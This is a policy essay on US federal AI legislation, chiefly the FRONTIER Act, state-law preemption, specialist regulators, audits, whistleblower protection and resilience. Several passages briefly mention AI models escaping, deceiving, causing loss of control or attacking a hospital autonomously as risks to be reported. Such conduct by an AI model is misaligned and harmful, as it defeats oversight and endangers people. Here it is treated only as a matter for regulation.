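The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

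The association's more concrete argument is that state laws can conflict. Its president, Matt Schruers, gives the example of laws that require a service to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information it could use to do so. Such conflicts add to the fixed costs that burden small firms most, and the International Center for Law & Economics (2025) shares this concern.

This is a good argument for harmonising rules on the use of AI, which thousands of small firms may have to follow. But the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause leaves those rules in place and targets state laws whose heaviest duties fall on a handful of rich developers, so the argument supports the clause only weakly. The clause would still spare those developers some duplicated work. Even Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, prefers a strong federal law on catastrophic risk to 50 different state laws,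 according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

A federal floor would only partly satisfy the industry, because any state could still go further. A developer might follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, as long as no other state's rules contradicted them. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts.

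### A specialist office beside the existing regulators

Washington could also divide the work by subject, with a specialist office overseeing frontier models and the existing regulators of employment, finance and health handling AI in their own fields. In December 2024 a House task force with equal numbers from both parties recommended regulating AI sector by sector, according to Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would create such an office in the Commerce Department to oversee frontier models.

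*LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that policies against algorithmic discrimination and policies against cyberattacks concern different systems, companies and trade-offs. Separate agencies for each would therefore seldom compete for the same lawyers or biologists.

The institutions would compete for engineers who can test a large model. Suppose the government employs 28 such engineers and a useful test takes a team of seven. If the specialist office and six other regulators get four engineers each, none has a full team. If they pool their engineers, they can field four teams, but someone has to decide which three bodies wait, and so has to rank the risks as a single agency would have done. The government could hire more engineers, but it would have to outbid AI companies for them.

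Developers could pay for part of the testing. The FRONTIER Act would make very large developers hire licensed organisations to verify their safeguards, which would leave less of this work to public staff. But those organisations need engineers, and could hire them away from regulators or from firms that audit hiring software. The bill would require a yearly report to Congress on whether the licensed organisations have enough capacity.

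Some problems would also involve both an existing regulator and the specialist office. If a model marks down job applicants with foreign names, the employment regulator sees complaints about many employers, while only the specialist office may have access to the model. The two bodies therefore need a duty to share findings. Butler questions whether existing agencies have enough expertise and coordination, and would prefer a more unified structure.

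Congress has a similar problem with its own committees. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker in January, has not ruled out a special panel on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions.

### Reports, audits and whistleblowers

Some measures help against both kinds of risk, so they partly avoid the competition between the two. Whether a measure helps against both depends on how legislators define it.

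The FRONTIER Act's duty to report incidents covers theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and certain kinds of deception by a model. Unlike California's law, the bill counts loss of control even when nobody is hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have been reportable. The duty would not cover a series of suicides after conversations with a chatbot. Extending the same reporting system to serious injuries of any kind would cost little compared with building a second one, but staff would have to read more reports and decide which to investigate first.

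Audits are harder to share because each test needs its own standard, even if an auditor with access to a model could test it for both bias and help with weapons. Schruers says lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures, and Fiefia worries about companies choosing and paying their own auditors. The FRONTIER Act would stop a large developer from hiring an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. It would also protect licensed verification organisations from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. They could lose their licences for poor work, but they would risk less than a professional who can be sued for negligence.

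Whistleblower protection is the easiest measure to share. An employee who knows that a company has hidden the results of a bias test or the escape of a model needs protection from dismissal in either case. The June draft included such protection, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act dropped it, even though the bill would let any member of the public report an incident. An employee could therefore be fired for reporting a danger, unless another law applied. State whistleblower laws would probably survive, since the preemption clause does not mention them.

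### Strengthening society's defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that the main approach to AI risk should be resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can cope with it better. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful models in a few hands. They think such limits are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a few companies, so one failure could affect everyone.

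In a phishing attack, a model that helps write an ordinary business email cannot detect that the sender will later add a link to malicious software. Email filters, browsers and operating systems are better placed to stop the attack, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Similarly, offline backups help a hospital recover from an attack whether it was carried out by a criminal gang or by an AI agent acting on its own.

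*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and co-authors, sets out a more detailed method for reducing the harm from a capability that is assumed to have spread to some extent. Society can intervene at three points. In the case of a cyberattack on a hospital, it can avoid the harmful use, for instance by deterring attackers, defend against the attack by fixing vulnerable software, or remedy the damage by restoring records and sending patients elsewhere. The method suits both familiar and novel dangers, and the paper presents it as a complement to controls on models.

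The case for adaptation gets stronger as controls wear off. If open models trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, as the AI Security Institute found, restricting a closed model gives defenders about that much time. But a hospital that needs two years to replace its old systems would be less than a third of the way through when an equally capable open model appeared.

Some threats could spread faster than society can adapt. International health planners hope to produce a vaccine against a new disease within 100 days. Suppose doctors detect an engineered virus when 100 people have it, and cases double every five days. After 100 days, cases would have doubled 20 times, to about 100 million. This is an upper estimate, because real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or stay at home. If better ventilation, masks and rapid tests stretched the doubling time to ten days,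 there would be only about 100,000 cases. Such defences can therefore prevent most of the harm from an attack, but a government would still have good reason to stop the virus from being made.

Adaptation also relies on learning. Bernardi and co-authors describe a cycle in which society assesses a risk, then develops and implements a response. Society cannot repeat that cycle after an irreversible disaster.

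Resilience does not always serve both purposes either. Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide access to AI for defenders, including through open models, but acknowledge that some of their proposals might make a superintelligent system harder to control. A government that takes that danger seriously would still have to choose between the two aims.

### Whether a narrow security agenda passes more easily

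Congress's record so far gives little support to Frazier's premise that a narrow security agenda can pass. In August 2026, Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, the Take It Down Act, which deals with a familiar harm. The FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties, but as of 9 September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action on the bill after its referral to committees in July.

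A security bill can fail even in a state run by the president's party. Fiefia's Utah bill applied only to models above 10^26 operations, and it passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". The bill died in the state Senate.

Narrow bills do seem more likely to pass, though. Obernolte and Trahan took the FRONTIER Act out of a 269-page draft that had drawn opposition from several sides. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, called it imperfect but said Congress needed a bill "that can actually pass" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Narrow laws on intimate images passed almost everywhere, while broad bills on algorithmic discrimination failed. The record is therefore better evidence for keeping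 bills narrow than for focusing them on novel threats.

Chip exports are better evidence for Frazier, who wants hardware-level limits on computing for high-risk uses. According to Lau and colleagues, by December the House's Republican speaker and Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had increased support for the restrictions. A limit on sales to China is also easier to present as a national security measure than a rule for American developers.

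The election of 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll asked about AI and data centres together, and voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been thinking of electricity bills. An earlier survey, cited in Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), found that 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The survey is evidence of general demand for regulation, but it does not show which risks people want Congress to address first.

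The proposals for the new Congress also vary in how much commerce they would disturb. Some would require incident reports or a way to shut a system down. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. A bill like that concerns novel threats, but it would not have the advantage Frazier expects from leaving most commerce alone.

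Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. President Trump has called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, but his administration wants Congress to override state AI laws, which gives him a reason to bargain.

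Congress may therefore have to accept preemption to pass a narrow security law. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium from a budget bill, and that November 36 state attorneys general from both parties opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). Trahan may lose Democrats and governors who want to protect state laws if she keeps the July clause, and Republicans if she replaces it with a floor. Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by the end of November. None of the three panellists who debated preemption on 1 December predicted that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year.
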